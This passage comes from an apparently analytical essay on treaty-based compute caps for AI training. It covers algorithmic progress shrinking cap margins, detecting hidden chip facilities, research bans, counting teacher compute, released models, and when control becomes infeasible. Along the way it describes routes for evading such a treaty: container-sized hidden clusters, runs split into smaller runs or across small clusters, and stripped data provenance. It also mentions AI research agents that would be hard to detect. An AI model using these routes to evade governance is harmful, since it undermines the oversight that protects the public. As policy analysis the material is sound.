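All these figures assume that progress continues at the same rate under a cap, but it could well slow down. The 60-fold estimate is for catch-up progress, which often relies on help from stronger models, and a cap would stop developers from training new ones. Some methods also help only in very large training runs, which a cap would prohibit.

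Progress can also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could use up most of a tenfold margin at once, with little warning. They also worry that entirely different approaches to AI might need far less compute.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

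A cap can be changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The draft treaty tries to avoid this problem by letting its technical body propose new limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from the governing council, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

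To keep the same margin, the coalition would have to divide the cap by r every year. Starting from 10²⁴, the cap would fall to the current monitoring line of 10²² after 4.2 years at the 3-fold rate, 2.0 years at the 10-fold rate and 1.1 years at the 60-fold rate. The drafters chose 10²², which sixteen H100s can reach in about a week, partly so that hobbyists would not cross the line by accident.

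The coalition would also have to know the rate of progress. After two years, the cap should be about 10²³ if progress is 3-fold a year, but 3 × 10²⁰ if it is 60-fold. The lower cap would forbid even the largest SWE-PreTrain model. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could gather some evidence of the rate by testing models from the monitored runs to see how much skill a given amount of compute now provides. But those tests would measure the rate for skills that models already have, which could differ from the rate for the dangerous ones.

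A lower cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily governments could find hidden computing facilities of different sizes. The table combines their findings with the time each facility would need for a training run, assuming its chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| Size in H100 chips | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
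| 10,000 | large cooling equipment, usually visible by satellite | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100 | a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive outside | 10 months | 29 days |

A cheater with a single container of chips would need most of a year to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a month to exceed a cap of 10²³. Electricity records would not help much in finding the cheater, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

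These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that roughly a million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced may be impossible to trace to an owner. They think governments could still track new chips fairly well because only a few companies make them, so the main difficulty is finding the chips that people already have.

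Closer monitoring costs more, and that cost could determine whether countries keep to a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. Larger stocks let a country that cheats catch up faster, so its rival has less time to respond and must monitor more closely. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

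The model relies on assumed costs and benefits, so the exact number of months is not reliable. It also covers a complete pause, not a cap that falls over time. But it does show a real problem with a falling cap, which would require more monitoring each year to preserve the same protection.

### Restricting research as well

Better methods use up the margin, so the draft treaty would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or weakens the treaty's inspections. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary here because developers could otherwise make up for the missing compute with better algorithms. Without the ban, they say, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

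A compute cap might by itself slow this research, since researchers need compute for their experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this on 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for its experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many of the improvements would have been possible under different limits.

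About half of the 36 advances would have been possible if no research team could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips per team would have allowed about as many. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly an eighth of what Chai used to train the largest SWE-PreTrain model.

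Those limits are much tighter than the ones in the draft treaty. Half of the improvements took less than about 10²¹ FLOP in total, a tenth of the amount at which a single training run would need approval. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study has gaps that could change the result in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a strict limit would probably have found ways to use less compute. The compute used for this kind of work has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, not counting the improvements that needed almost none. If that continued until 2028, the median would be around 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap might then slow research considerably. The study doesn't cover post-training, which produced much of the improvement in small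 agents.

A legal ban on research could do more than a cap, if governments could enforce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automated review of a company's code. But Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster large enough for experiments of about 10²¹ FLOP.

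Inspectors would have some advantages, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers would still need big test runs to find the good ones. Scher also thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can currently advance the most capable models, and that most of them would obey the law. He guesses informally that effort on this research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

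If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce a yearly improvement factor of r to r^0.1. A tenfold margin would last 21 years instead of 2.1 at the slowest rate, and 5.6 years instead of 0.6 at the fastest. On these assumptions, even a ban that many people broke would protect the cap far better than any schedule of reductions.

The assumption that progress slows in proportion to the number of researchers lost probably overstates the slowdown. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. Those who continued illegally might also be unusually committed or have a government's support.

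AI systems that do research themselves are a more serious problem. Scher notes that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Small coding agents could therefore help undermine the treaty without being dangerous themselves. Today's small agents are unreliable on long tasks, but writing and debugging experimental code is close to what they already do.

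The research that improves small agents is also cheap and hard to define. Kim and colleagues more than quadrupled Qwen3.5-4B's score by changing only the harness. The draft treaty's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so it seems to exclude better harnesses too. A broader definition could include harnesses, but it might also cover much of ordinary software development.

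### Counting post-training and teachers

A cap could also count all the compute behind a model, not just its pre-training. The draft treaty already counts post-training, and its limit of 10²³ FLOP covers any further training of older models. This limit would stop very large modifications, but FrogNano's developers could have repeated their entire training about 90 times before reaching it. To prevent post-training like FrogNano's, the limit would need to be around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can reach in less than four days at 40% of peak speed.

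The limit also applies to each training run separately. FrogNano's training had five rounds, and a developer could present each round of a longer program as a separate run. The coalition would need a rule for adding up the compute from all the rounds.

The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. A teacher model that writes examples for a student doesn't adjust any parameters, so the compute it uses apparently wouldn't count. Including that compute would be simple in principle. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, counts both the compute a 70-billion-parameter teacher uses to generate examples and the compute used to train an 8-billion-parameter student on them. By the usual estimates, the teacher uses 140 billion operations per token and training the student uses 48 billion, so the teacher accounts for about three-quarters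 of the total.

Even so, the totals are small compared with the caps. *It's All Training* (2026) estimates that producing a public collection of synthetic training text took about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the amount that would need approval. The estimate excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for training the models that wrote the text.

Counting the teacher's own training as well would raise the totals much more. The 4-billion-parameter mini-coder's total, for example, would rise from just under the strictest cap to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

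This rule would add little for new teacher models, because the cap would already apply to their own training runs. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* mentions plans to train larger models and use them to improve a small one, and the treaty could block the larger models directly. The rule would matter mainly for existing teachers. Regulators can't undo the compute already spent on those models, so counting it would in effect ban anyone from training on their outputs.

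Such a ban would be very hard to enforce. Millions of trajectories are already public, and a developer can remove any sign of which model wrote them. Inspectors would see a developer's training data only for runs above 10²² FLOP. Training mini-coder on its 400,000 trajectories took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, just over 1% of that threshold. Counting a teacher's compute helps predict what small models will be able to do, but is a poor way to stop people from training them.

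### Models that are already public

All these replies concern future training, so none of them removes a model that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers had released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues concede that governments can't prevent people from using the released models. Their treaty would allow that use and try to prevent only large modifications.

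Small agents are especially easy to keep because a model like Nanbeige4.2-3B fits on a cheap USB stick. The memory problems described in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* still make long tasks difficult on a personal computer, but these problems will shrink as computers and software improve.

Even the largest open models could stay in use without oversight as teachers for training other models. Barnett's *The Closing Window* puts the leading ones at about 1 terabyte. The draft treaty would leave clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory unmonitored, so these models would just about fit on one.

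Regulators therefore could not fully undo the mistake of setting the cap too high. Suppose they allow models up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer releases one that later turns out to be dangerous after some cheap post-training. Lowering the cap would prevent others from training a similar model from scratch, but it would not remove the copies people already had. Regulators would have to set the cap low enough to allow for everything that people might later do to a released model, including better harnesses and post-training methods that nobody has invented yet.

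Keeping a model private only partly solves the problem. Barnett points out that developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, and no known method can prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch the computers that can run it as well as those that can train new models. That is a much larger job, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run.

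### When compute limits stop working

Barnett asks at what point governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development. He argues that a training cap works only if training an advanced model requires a large cluster that governments can monitor, and if the models people can train below the cap are not dangerous.

Algorithmic progress weakens both conditions. At first, governments can respond by lowering the cap for monitored clusters. Later, people might be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. In Barnett's example, control becomes infeasible once someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

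The decay formula can roughly estimate when that could happen. A fast gaming card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A skill that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit within that yearly total after about 7.3 years at the 3-fold rate, 3.5 years at the 10-fold rate and 2.0 years at the 60-fold rate. A skill that takes 10²⁷ would need a further 4.2, 2.0 or 1.1 years. These dates assume that the minimum keeps falling at the same rate until it has shrunk by a factor of thousands or hundreds of thousands, and it might stop falling well before then.

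Other developments could end control sooner. People might learn to spread one training run across many clusters, each too small to monitor. Someone might release a model that can automate AI research, which would make a ban on human research much less useful. Chips might also spread to so many owners that governments could no longer find them all. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

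He also argues that governments probably wouldn't recognize the point of no return when they reached it, because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. He therefore recommends cheaper steps now, including tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to verify what chips are being used for. These steps wouldn't restrict training yet, but they would make a cap possible later.

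Small agents offer a partial warning system. Researchers could estimate every few months how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on tests of hacking, AI research or other worrying skills, as the earlier sections did for software repair. That would show how fast the margin is shrinking for skills that some model already has, but not how much margin is left for skills that no model has yet, which the treaty is mainly meant to prevent.
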